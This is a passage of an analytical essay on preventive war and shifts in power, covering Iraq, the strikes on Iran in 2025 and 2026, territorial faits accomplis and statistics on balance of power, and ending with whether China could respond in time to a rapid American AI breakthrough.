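Debs and Monteiro treat the 2003 invasion of Iraq as a preventive war caused by uncertainty. In a passage quoted in the discussion below Kocher's article, the political scientist David Lake objects that there was hardly any uncertainty, because everyone in the administration was absolutely convinced that Iraq was developing such weapons. Another reader made nearly the opposite objection, citing reports that a CIA source had told American leaders in 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons. Someone replied that officials might have suspected that the source was a double agent.

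Lake's objection is less damaging than it seems, because officials who are sure that a programme exists can still be unsure how far it has advanced. The inspections are a more serious problem for the model, in which a rival that gets better information and finds nothing should be less willing to attack. In early 2003 the United States was getting its best information in years, and it attacked anyway. American officials could answer that Iraq was good at hiding things, as it had shown before 1991. But if they would not have believed inspectors who found nothing, inspections could not have prevented the war.

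Other explanations of the war give the weapons a smaller role. Several senior officials had urged President Clinton in the late 1990s to remove Saddam, so they may have been ready to believe the worst about him. Butt (2019), in *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq in 2003?*, argues that the United States wanted to demonstrate its power after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the weapons mainly served as a justification. Others stress oil or the hope of spreading democracy. These accounts better explain why the administration did not give the inspectors more time, while the fear of hidden weapons better explains why it could win so much support for the war. Iraq shows that a government can attack a state that is not arming, but it is weaker evidence that the United States did so for the reasons in the model.

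### Waiting until the weapon is close

In Debs and Monteiro's model, a state gets only one attempt to build a weapon. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) allows many rounds, and the weapon may arrive in any of them. War depends on the shift in power that states expect, and is more likely when they expect a large, probable and lasting one. A state may therefore attack when no weapon was coming, or do nothing just before one arrives.

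In their view, the United States left the Soviet programme alone partly because it expected the Soviet bomb to take much longer than it did. They contrast this with accounts that stress moral doubts or a lack of readiness for war. Their explanation fits the years before the Soviet test well, but not 1950, when Truman knew about the bomb and still refused to attack.

Bas and Coe also describe how a completed shift can create a danger of preventive war. A state that has suddenly gained a new weapon may attack because it expects to lose its lead soon. In the early nineteenth century, European ships began trading muskets to Maori tribes in New Zealand. The first tribes to get them tried to destroy or enslave tribes that had none, and Bas and Coe argue that they did so partly to stop the others from catching up. The claim about completed change therefore holds only if neither side expects a further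 shift.

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state that can observe a rival's nuclear programme only imperfectly. Unless the two reach a deal, the state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks. It waits because war is destructive and the programme may never succeed. If the rival gets the weapon before the state attacks, there is no war.

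Waiting is also risky. Suppose the chance that a programme will finish is 2 per cent in its first year, then 5, 10, 15 and 25 per cent. The rival will attack once the chance for the coming year is above 20 per cent, so it waits four years and attacks at the start of the fifth. By then there is a 29 per cent chance that the bomb already exists, even though the rival has judged the odds correctly every year. If it misjudges them, it may attack a programme that was making no progress. In Bas and Coe's account, chance determines whether the rival is surprised by a finished bomb or starts a war, and some of these wars are "mistaken".

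The same logic affects negotiations. In another paper, Bas and Coe find that a deal to stop a programme is most likely either early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous because the state has more to give up by then. It is also backed by the threat of immediate war instead of sanctions. A state that expects a generous late deal will turn down an early one and continue its programme.

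### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Iran's programme was slow, and outsiders had watched it closely since its secret sites became public in 2002. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted limits on enrichment. For at least ten years, these would have kept it at least a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production*. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran later exceeded the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, below the roughly 90 per cent needed for a bomb. The Express Tribune (2026) reported an IAEA estimate that the stockpile would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

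Iran and the United States began talks in April 2025. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection obligations, and Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit the plant on 13 June, but Israel began its bombing campaign that morning.

Israel hit nuclear sites, scientists and senior commanders. On 22 June the United States attacked three sites with more than 125 aircraft. Seven B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bunker-busting bombs on Natanz and Fordow, and a submarine fired over two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan. The American operation took 25 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fighting ended on 24 June.

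Israel called its attack "pre-emptive" and said that Iran was "closer than ever to obtaining a nuclear weapon", according to a House of Commons Library briefing that Tax Research UK reposted. But an attack to stop a state from getting a weapon is preventive. Israel's claim about how close Iran was is also disputed. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* notes that Iran had been on the threshold of a weapon for more than a year, and that nobody had presented evidence of a decision to cross it. In March 2025, American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a bomb. The association opposed the rationale for the strikes, but the American assessment is harder to dismiss because it came from a government that then joined the attack.

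The bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* attributes most of the damage to Israel's campaign. Afterwards, American intelligence agencies thought Iran would need about nine months to a year to build a bomb. It was unclear what had happened to the enriched uranium. The IAEA believed about half of it had been in tunnels at Isfahan, but it had withdrawn its inspectors and could not check.

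Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in July. The two sides agreed in September on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared that agreement void in November, according to the text of an IAEA report that the Iranian news site Tabnak (2026) published.

### The war of 2026

Talks between Iran and the United States resumed in February 2026, while American forces gathered in the region. On 27 February the Omani foreign minister, who was mediating, announced a breakthrough. He said Iran had agreed never to stockpile enriched uranium and to accept full inspections. The next day the United States and Israel attacked, and their first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

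A late deal of the kind Bas and Coe describe may have been close, but accounts of the talks differ. The American envoy, Steve Witkoff, said Iran had insisted on its right to enrich and boasted of how many bombs its uranium could make. Diplomats who knew about the talks said he had misrepresented the exchange. If they are right, one side failed to understand what the other was offering, and poor information contributed to the war along with the programme itself.

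The attackers' aims went beyond preventing Iran from building a nuclear weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026), Trump's stated objectives included destroying Iran's missiles and missile industry. The House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026) adds regime change to these aims. Some members of Congress asked why a second attack was necessary, since Trump had said that the first had "completely and totally obliterated" Iran's key enrichment sites. Others supported him and cited Iran's efforts to rebuild.

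Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American allies, and blocked the Strait of Hormuz. A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June both broke down, and the conflict was still going on in November.

The second war seems to have done the nuclear programme less harm than the first. The Express Tribune's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reports that American assessments from May 2026 found only limited further damage to the programme. Supporters of the war replied that it had destroyed the defence industry that shielded the programme. Both claims can be true, since the early targets were mostly leaders, missiles and conventional military sites, according to RUSI's *US and Israeli Strikes on Iran* (2026).

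The build-up to this war shows roughly how quickly the United States could respond. On 23 January Trump announced that a fleet was on its way, and the strikes began about five weeks later. If the earlier American estimate was right, Iran would have needed most of a year to build a bomb, so the United States could assemble a large force and still attack many months before a weapon was ready. Much of this speed came from bases, aircraft and plans already in place, including those the two countries had used in June, and France had nothing comparable in 1866.

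### What gave the attackers their chance

Years of inspections and intelligence had shown the attackers where Iran's main plants were, which made the strikes possible. This knowledge does not explain why the strikes came in 2025, because the plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been publicly known for well over a decade by then.

Iran's position short of a weapon explains more, because it had enough uranium to frighten its enemies but no bomb to deter them. Outsiders could see the uranium better than any other part of the programme, and the Arms Control Association notes that the work of turning it into a weapon would be harder to detect. The last step of a decades-long programme could therefore be short and partly hidden. In terms of Debs and Monteiro's model, Iran's rivals had good evidence that it could build a bomb but poor evidence of whether it had decided to.

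This position had lasted for more than a year, so something else probably affected the timing. Israel and Iran had attacked each other directly in 2024, and fighting had weakened Iran's allies. RUSI thought that in 2026 Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, were treating Iran as weak enough to defeat from the air. A government needs less evidence before it attacks if the war looks easier to win. The 2026 war fits this explanation better than it fits Bas and Coe's idea that governments wait until a weapon is imminent, because Iran was probably further from a bomb than it had been before June 2025. Visibility of the programme was also much worse by then, so good visibility can hardly have been the main cause of the second attack.

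North Korea's programme was also slow and visible, but nobody attacked it. The Clinton administration considered bombing its reactor at Yongbyon in 1994 but made a deal instead. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 while American troops were gathering near Iraq, and tested a bomb in October 2006. Its artillery could already hit Seoul, so a war would have been terribly destructive even before it had a nuclear weapon. In Powell's model, a war can be too destructive to be worth fighting, however large the shift in power. The contrast with Iraq also shows why it is hard to choose between explanations of that war. A government that feared weapons and a government that wanted to display its power would both have preferred to attack the country that could do less damage in return.

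Iran's restraint is some evidence for deterrence. Iran stayed short of a bomb for years while its rivals watched, as the model predicts for a visible programme, but it was attacked anyway. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten strikes on nuclear programmes, and many of the targets were under IAEA inspection. A state that stays below the threshold has to rely on its rivals believing that it will not cross it later, and it cannot commit itself to that.

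The strikes have made that belief harder to hold. In November 2026 the IAEA reported that it still had no access to the bombed sites and did not know the location of the Isfahan plant it had planned to inspect on 13 June 2025. Its head, Rafael Grossi, had said in June that there was a "widespread impression" that the uranium was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of the uranium to other uses. That uncertainty is not evidence that Iran is building a bomb, and Iran continues to deny that it is.

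Dolzikova argues in *Darya Dolzikova comments on US strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities* that force alone can roll the programme back only incrementally. Bas and Coe noted that a limited attack, unlike a decisive war, might have to be repeated. The second attack on Iran came eight months after the first, and by then the attackers could see less of the programme. Iran's rivals know that if it decided to build a weapon now, it would have a better chance of finishing undetected than it had in early 2025. In the worked example, a fall in the chance of detection from 0.8 to 0.5 turned a secure peace into a probable war.

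## Territorial seizures and unequal rivals: what the statistics show

Political scientists have tried to count how often states put up with a change they failed to prevent, and how often weak states give way to strong ones, because a few famous cases cannot show either. For faits accomplis, the closest thing to a large sample is the record of land that one state has seized from another.

### Land seized and land handed over

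The political scientist Daniel Altman distinguishes three ways of taking territory: brute force, coercion and fait accompli. He compares them to ways of stealing a wallet. A robber can kill the owner and take the wallet, threaten to shoot unless the owner hands it over, or grab it and hope that the owner lets the matter drop. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) gives, in the same order, the examples of Germany's conquest of France, its acquisition of the Sudetenland and Russia's seizure of Crimea.

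Altman counted the land grabs and the public threats that gained territory between 1918 and 2016.

| Period | Land grabs | Territory ceded under a public threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1944 | 30 | 11 |
| 1945–2016 | 82 | 2 |
| Whole period | 112 | 13 |

Land grabs happened slightly more than once a year in both periods, although there were far more states after 1945. Successful threats almost disappeared.

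In 28 of the 112 cases, the victim was trying to retake its land straight away, and Altman counts each attempt as a separate land grab. The other 84 were original seizures, so victims immediately tried to reverse a third of them. Fewer than half of all land grabs started a war, and a smaller share led to a long and intense one.

These figures support the claim about completed change, but Altman's definitions make that result more likely. He leaves out attempts to conquer whole states, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, which victims are least likely to accept. In slides that the research firm NSI (2018) published, he describes the fait accompli as a way to avoid war that works only when the aims are limited. He also counts only public threats, so a government that gave up land after a private warning would not appear in the table.

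Totals depend on how a seizure is defined. In another count, cited in the Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, Altman found 65 limited seizures since 1945. His new book covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), the book also shows that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945. This is consistent with each seizure carrying a low risk of war, because wars between states have been rare.

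The seized land was often worth little. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that its material or ethnic value largely cannot explain the seizures since 1945. They think people often seize territory to be seen doing so, and that military officers' careers are one reason. A government that lets a rival keep a nearly empty island might respond very differently to losing the ability to defend itself.

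### When the victim gives way

Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) presented the first formal model focused on the tactic. In the model, a dissatisfied state can bargain, fight or seize what it wants, and the balance of power stays fixed. War on the Rocks summarises his explanation as a commitment problem.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how such a problem can arise. Two states dispute a prize worth 1. Each would win a war half the time, and war destroys a fifth of the prize, so each can expect 0.4 from fighting. The challenger holds 0.3 of the prize and the defender 0.7. If the defender makes the offers, it will concede just enough to raise the challenger's share to 0.4.

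The challenger can do better by choosing the division itself. Once its troops have dug in, the defender has to start the fighting. *Salami Tactics* (2021) treats this burden as central to such seizures. Suppose it lowers what the defender can expect from a war by 0.1, to 0.3. The defender will then accept any seizure that leaves it at least 0.3, so the challenger can raise its own share to 0.7.

A defender that expects the seizure would rather fight at once for 0.4 than be left with 0.3. Both sides would prefer an even split to a war, but the challenger cannot credibly promise to stop at half when it could take 0.7 and keep it. Tarar likewise finds that expecting a seizure can lead to preventive war. Surprise therefore protects the challenger, as it protects very fast alliances in Benson and Smith's model.

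The challenger also has to guess how much the defender will tolerate. If the defender might be able to retake the land without extra losses, the challenger can safely take only 0.6, leaving the defender 0.4. It could instead risk taking 0.7, but it would get 0.4 if war followed. The risk is worth taking when the chance of war is below one in three. Some wars over seized land may therefore happen because the challenger took a reasonable risk and the defender fought back.

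Tarar's model leaves out shifts in power. Hastey (2020), in *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, adds them and finds that preventive war is more likely when states can seize territory. A rising state can expect to take more once it is strong, so its rival has more to fear from waiting. In his model, seizures become more likely as the shift proceeds, and a large one comes when the shift ends.

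The size of this effect is easy to work out in a simple version of Powell's model. Suppose a seizure costs the rising state an amount a, which is less than d, the share that war destroys. After the shift, the declining state has to concede enough to make a seizure not worth its cost. It keeps a more than it could expect from a war, where previously it could have kept up to d more. If it is very patient, it attacks beforehand when

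D(1 − d) > a.

With d = 0.2 and a = 0.05, a rise of just over 0.06 in the rival's chance of winning is enough to cause war, compared with 0.25 before. The steps of 0.1 that seemed harmless in the earlier example are now too large. Easy seizures make gradual shifts much more dangerous, while the sudden jump from 0.3 to 0.7 was already large enough to cause war. This is stronger evidence that shifts in general are dangerous than that fast ones are especially so.

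### The Falklands and Crimea

On 2 April 1982 Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic that it had long claimed. Fewer than a hundred British marines defended the islands, and they surrendered the same day. Argentina's military government expected Britain to accept the loss, but the first ships of a British task force sailed three days later. British troops retook the island of South Georgia in late April, landed on the Falklands in May, and accepted the Argentine surrender on 14 June. About 650 Argentines and 255 British servicemen died.

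Britain had nuclear weapons and a far stronger navy than Argentina, but neither prevented the invasion of the Falklands. Altman argues in his slides that a state can deter a full-scale attack and still fail to deter a fait accompli. Britain had too little time to prevent the seizure, but it was strong enough to retake the islands afterward because Argentina had gained no lasting advantage that would make a later war hopeless.

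Timing still mattered, because Britain would have found it considerably harder to respond if Argentina had waited until the sale of the aircraft carrier *Invincible* to Australia was complete. Britain had agreed to the sale in February, and the ship became one of the two carriers in the task force.

Argentina's leaders also had domestic reasons to hurry. Large crowds protested against the government in Buenos Aires days before the invasion. The dissertation *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, whose cases include the Falklands, finds that domestic turbulence makes land grabs more likely. It also finds that leaders who face a high risk of overthrow and have poor information make seizures that are more likely to escalate. A government under such domestic pressure may seize land even when its foreign position gives it little reason to.

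Russia was far more successful in Crimea. In late February 2014, days after Ukraine's president fled the country, Russian soldiers without insignia took over the Crimean parliament and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March. According to the Army War College, Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles, two million citizens and almost all of its navy, and suffered only one casualty. Ukraine's acting defence minister said in March that only about 6,000 of its 41,000 ground troops were ready for combat. To fight for Crimea, Ukraine would have had to attack a much stronger state while its new government was still taking over.

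Ukraine did not fight for Crimea in 2014, but it never accepted the annexation. That April, war began in eastern Ukraine between the government and Russian-backed separatists. In February 2022 Russia launched a full-scale invasion and advanced on Kyiv, and Ukraine fought back with an army it had spent eight years rebuilding. Four years before the invasion, The National Interest had written that Ukraine would almost certainly have fought in 2014 if Russia had sought Kyiv and not just Crimea.

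The seizure of Crimea in 2014 counts as a success if success means that Ukraine did not respond with war within weeks. But eight years later Russia, rather than a defeated Ukraine seeking revenge, started a larger war. Russian leaders may have feared Ukraine's growing military ties with the West, or the ease of the first seizure may have led them to expect another easy success. Either way, neither side had treated the change of 2014 as complete.

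These two cases show why lost territory is an imperfect measure of lost power. A state can lose territory without losing any of its ability to fight, as Britain did in 1982. A state whose prospects in a war have become much worse has less reason to fight over what it has lost, so the record of land grabs may understate how often such a state would give way. But it also has more reason to fear what its rival will do next.

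### Equal and unequal rivals

Statistics on overwhelming advantage come from an older debate. Supporters of the balance of power expect rough equality, or parity, to keep the peace, because neither side can be confident of winning. Power transition theorists instead expect a large advantage, or preponderance, to keep the peace, and they think the danger comes when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the leading state.

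A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler tested the theory in *The War Ledger* (1980). They compared pairs of the strongest powers over periods of roughly twenty years between 1860 and 1975 and used national output to measure power.

| Relation between the two powers | Periods without war | Periods with war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 4 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, neither overtaking | 6 | 0 |
| Roughly equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

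War occurred only where one power was overtaking the other, and then only half the time. But twenty periods is a very small sample, and one world war can affect several pairs at once. Five of the twenty periods, or 25 per cent, included a war. If every pair had faced that risk, four unequal pairs would all have avoided war by luck about a third of the time, so the table is better evidence about overtaking than about preponderance.

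Stuart Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) uses a much larger sample of about 200,000 observations, one for each pair of states in each year from 1816 to 1965. Bremer measured power with an index of military, industrial and population figures, and classed an advantage of more than ten to one as overwhelming. He found that war was less likely to begin between states this unequal, even after controlling for other conditions.

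The advantage in power was a fairly weak protection against war, ranking fifth of the six conditions that mattered in Bremer's analysis. Whether the two states shared a border mattered most, followed by whether they were allies, had advanced economies or were democracies. Most pairs of states also have little to fight about, and the risk of war in any one year is tiny whatever the balance of power. Bremer's evidence points in the same direction as the claim about deterrence, but the effect is too small to suggest that a large advantage in power could make up for a serious dispute.

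In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), Kim and Morrow doubted that the moment of overtaking has special importance. They argued that rising states press for concessions whenever they expect to gain from doing so. If other states can foresee the rise, they concede step by step, so grievances do not build up as the challenger approaches parity. A predictable shift should affect the rising state's demands in the same way whether it brings that state to 70, 100 or 130 per cent of its rival's strength. In their model, war is more likely when states expect smaller losses from fighting.

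They also found that measures of power have to include allies. A declining state tends to look for allies, so a rival may surpass that state's own resources years before it surpasses those of the whole coalition. Allies can also make a war larger. Kim and Morrow point out that the First World War began with Austria's attack on Serbia and spread when other powers joined. Even a state with an overwhelming advantage over one rival could therefore start a much larger war than it expected.

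In the bargaining model in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019), a rising power's growing strength can make conflict more or less likely, depending partly on the losses from conflict and the advantage of moving first.

This research provides much more evidence about the size of the gap in power than about how quickly it changes. *The War Ledger* separates pairs in which one state was overtaking the other from pairs that were simply equal, but its twenty-year periods are too long to show whether an overtaking took months or a decade. Organski had argued that a rapid rise is more dangerous because it leaves the leading state little time to adjust. Kim and Morrow's reasoning also suggests that rapid shifts are more dangerous, since step-by-step concessions require a shift that both sides can see coming.

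Bremer's index has a different weakness. It combines population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, soldiers and military spending, so it does not register a country's first nuclear weapon. It therefore misses the significance of the American atomic bombings in August 1945 and the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949.

### Why weak states refuse

The claim about deterrence assumes that a much weaker state will accept its rival's terms. Todd Sechser tested this assumption with 210 cases from 1918 to 2001 in which one state threatened force to make another change its behaviour. The threatening state was usually much stronger, but its target gave in fully in fewer than half of the cases.

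In *Goliath's Curse* (2010), Sechser argues that a challenger's strength can make its threats less effective. A target that gives in shows that it will yield to pressure, and a powerful challenger is well placed to make more demands. Suppose the target would lose 0.3 in a war and its rival demands 0.1. The target would concede if this were the only demand, but if it expects three more equal demands, giving in would lose it 0.4 in total, so it does better to fight over the first. Stalin reasoned similarly when he refused to make concessions during the American atomic monopoly.

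A strong state could make up for the target's fear of further demands by asking for less or offering something in return. But the target has reason to exaggerate its fear to get better terms, so the strong state may offer too little. This combines the commitment problem with poor information, and a larger advantage removes neither. With a larger advantage, the strong state would lose less in a war, so the target has more reason to expect further demands.

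Success rates can mislead, however. In an example from the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a strong state demands 90 per cent of what is in dispute and a weak one demands 30 per cent. If each gets its way half the time, the strong state gains three times as much on average, despite the equal success rate. Sechser models the same trade-off in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, where larger demands bring more risk of war. Powerful states may therefore have a low success rate because they demand more, not because their power is useless.

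This objection weakens the argument that advantage has no value in bargaining, but it gives little support to the idea that advantage brings peace. If strong states use their strength to demand more until the risk of war is as high as before, they gain more from each dispute without making war any rarer.

### American preponderance after 1991

The collapse of the Soviet Union left the United States far stronger than any other state. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), William Wohlforth argued that this advantage would promote peace and last for decades. The United States led in economic, military and technological power at once, so no major power could adopt a policy that depended on defeating it in war. There was no rivalry for first place, and lesser powers had less reason to compete for security. Any state that tried to catch up would also alarm its neighbours long before it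 threatened the United States.

Nuno Monteiro, who co-wrote *Known Unknowns*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He calculated that the United States had been at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years since the end of the Cold War, fighting Iraq twice, Serbia over Kosovo, and the Taliban in Afghanistan. Its first two decades of dominance made up less than 10 per cent of its history but more than a quarter of its time at war.

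Monteiro argues that a weak state with no powerful ally cannot balance against the United States and cannot be sure what the United States will demand next. It may try to get nuclear weapons or refuse to give way, and the United States may then attack it. If the United States instead keeps out of a region, the states there may fight each other, and he thinks no American strategy avoids both dangers.

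The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because Wohlforth was mainly concerned with great powers. No great power attacked the United States in those years, as his theory predicts, although nuclear weapons and trade may also explain this. Monteiro accepts that a world with one great power has no great-power wars. But before each of the four wars he lists, a far weaker government rejected American demands. Iraq refused to leave Kuwait in 1991, Serbia rejected the terms offered at Rambouillet in 1999, and the Taliban would not hand over Osama bin Laden in 2001. In March 2003, Saddam Hussein ignored an ultimatum to leave Iraq.

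Overwhelming advantage therefore seems better at preventing attacks on the state that has it than at making others obey, and the claim about deterrence needs both. A dominant state that made few demands might have a fairly peaceful world, but the record after 1991 suggests that such restraint is difficult when a war against a weak opponent seems likely to bring few losses.

The American wars also involved governments very different from the declining states in Powell's model, because Iraq, Serbia and the Taliban had never been close to matching the United States. A great power that had just fallen behind a rival it once equaled would have larger forces, more to lose and probably more allies than these governments, so it is hard to say whether it would behave like them or like the cautious great powers in Wohlforth's argument.

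### Wars that did not happen and shifts that rarely do

Successful deterrence usually leaves no record. Suppose a hundred states have a grievance against an equal rival. Forty start a crisis, and twenty of these crises end in war. Another hundred have a grievance against a far stronger rival. Only five start a crisis, and four of these crises end in war. Someone who studied only crises would find that 80 per cent led to war when the rival was far stronger and 50 per cent when the rival was equal. Yet the rival's large advantage had prevented most of the wars, reducing them from twenty to four.

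Bremer reduces this problem by including pairs of states that had no crisis, but he cannot eliminate it, because nobody knows which of those pairs stayed at peace out of fear and which had no quarrel. Sechser's data are more vulnerable to it because they include only cases where a state made a threat. They omit cases where a weak state gave way before its rival threatened it, or never challenged the rival at all.

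The record of land grabs has the opposite bias. States choose when to seize territory, and mostly do so where they expect no resistance. Two thirds of victims did not immediately try to take their land back, but this is weak evidence of how victims would respond to a change that their rival had not chosen for its low risk. The record also omits governments that considered a seizure and decided it was too dangerous.

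Sudden shifts between great powers are also too rare to show statistically how often they lead to war, and the large samples consist almost entirely of slower shifts. Prussia in 1866 and Germany in 1940 transformed the balance of power in Europe within weeks, but both did so by fighting. The atomic bomb gave the United States a sudden advantage in 1945, when the Soviet Union had no practical way to attack it. In 1991 the Soviet state fell apart within months of a failed coup, while its leaders were struggling for control at home and still had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an invasion. In all four cases, an obvious factor other than speed affected whether war followed.

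## Whether a rival could respond in time to a rapid AI breakthrough

Some people who build AI expect it to cause the next sudden shift in power between great states. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed human performance across a broad range of tasks, and superintelligence would exceed human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. A country that built superintelligence well before its rivals might gain a decisive strategic advantage. The United States leads in AI and China is its closest competitor, so most writers treat the United States as the rising state and China as the declining one, but the reasoning would be the same if China led.

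Whether China could respond in time depends on how fast AI models improve, how long armed forces take to turn a better model into something they can use in war, and how long China takes to respond. The odds of winning mostly change once armed forces can use the better model, so the shift in power isn't complete until then.

A sudden leap in AI does not always shift power suddenly, because armed forces may need time to make use of it. Suppose an American company makes a great leap in three months, without warning, and the American armed forces need another twelve months to use it. If China needs six months from the start of the leap to respond, it cannot respond before the leap is over, but it still has nine months to spare before the armed forces can use it. If the armed forces need only one month, China is two months too late.

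### How fast AI models are improving

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's task horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in 50% of attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated the horizon at one hour for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. It found that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to a fifth, and later estimates, including one from the UK AI Security Institute, put the doubling time at about four months. At that pace horizons grow eightfold in a year, compared with about seventeenfold at the 89-day rate.

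METR can no longer measure the strongest models well. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its current tasks give unreliable results above that level.

AI companies also report how much of their own research AI does. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings. Also in September, OpenAI claimed to have an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks lasting a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. According to Help Net Security, people had to step in during more than half of the intern's successful tasks of four to eight hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*,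 Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results.

AI that does AI research could speed up its own development. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that even a tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into a year. Nobody yet knows whether such a speed-up is possible, or how long it would last before a shortage of chips or slow experiments held it back.

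None of these figures measures military power. METR's tasks are mostly software work, and automating a company's research does not by itself give its country more weapons. The figures also describe one side at a time, while a shift in power depends on the gap between the two sides. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that the United States would not become supreme by reaching superintelligence a week before China.

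Faster AI progress could leave China further behind in capability even if its delay in months stayed the same. If Chinese models are six months behind and the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, American models can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. If that length doubled every two months, American models with the same six-month lead could handle tasks eight times as long.

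### From a better model to a stronger military

How long it takes to convert a breakthrough into military power depends on the weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues list several that superintelligence might make possible, including a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, a way of tracking nuclear submarines, and a reliable defence against missiles. A cyberweapon might need little more than the model and a way into the target's networks. To track submarines, a navy would probably need sensors across large parts of the ocean, and for a missile defence, a country would have to build interceptors.

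*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays whose contributors disagree on many points. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, expects procurement rules, caution and a preference for human control to slow the military's use of AI, but he thinks competition will make these delays intolerable. In Delaney's scenario, the leading state builds an economic and industrial advantage before a military one.

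For most weapons, then, a rival would probably still have time to respond after the breakthrough. But an attack might achieve less by then. A strike on a data centre during training could set a project back badly, but once the model is finished, the company can copy it to other sites. The leading state could also use its AI to hold back a rival's AI projects long before it had built any new weapons. China might therefore have to act before the leading state had turned much of its AI lead into weapons, even if China's odds in a war had hardly changed.

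A transition that takes months counts as only moderately fast in this debate. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence into fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). He thought people would have almost no chance to react to a fast transition. In a moderate one they would have some chance, but little time to analyse the situation or solve difficult coordination problems. They could use existing institutions but would not have time to build new ones. He also expected turbulence as groups tried to position themselves to gain from the change.

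If Bostrom is right about moderate transitions, China's ability to respond would depend mainly on what it had already prepared. France was in a similar position in July 1866, when it had only weeks to act and its army needed months to get ready.

### How the United States could outrun China

A rival could most obviously fail to respond in time if AI capability jumped unexpectedly. A new algorithm could make existing chips far more productive, and satellites would not detect it. Delaney accepts that this could catch China unawares, but he would find it surprising because progress has been fairly steady so far. The record since 2024 partly supports him, since the length of tasks AI can complete has grown very fast but at a rate outsiders could track and extrapolate. This trend is weaker evidence about what happens once AI does most of the research, because nobody has observed that stage.

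China could also follow American AI progress closely and still not believe that a breakthrough was coming. According to Delaney, influential people in China appear more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's large language models can lead to superintelligence. If they kept doubting and turned out to be wrong, China might be working on other designs while American companies succeeded with the current one. Stalin likewise had good intelligence about the atomic bomb but made little use of it until Hiroshima.

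Chinese leaders would also have to decide when American progress had become intolerable. AI improves through many small steps, none of which clearly calls for an attack, whereas a nuclear test is a single event. The United States could add computing power and lengthen its training runs a little at a time. The red line most often proposed is the point where AI begins to speed up its own development. Anthropic's figures show that this point is hard to identify, since there is no obvious reason to be alarmed at 26 per cent but not at 20.

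Even a government convinced of the threat might hesitate for too long, and deciding to attack could easily take longer than the attack itself. Delaney observes that missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, and that Chinese leaders might not rethink their policy fast enough. Cyberattacks are much more familiar than such strikes.

### What gives China time

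Training a leading model takes huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues note that satellites could easily observe a large government project in the American desert. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, add that China could also track energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers. They think it unlikely that the United States could get close to superintelligence without China noticing.

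Rivals can learn more from a country's data centres about how much it could do than about what it is doing. Brundage points out that one country can secretly control computing power in another, that the same chips can serve many purposes, and that algorithms matter as well as hardware. Similarly, Iran's rivals knew more in 2025 about its uranium than about its intentions.

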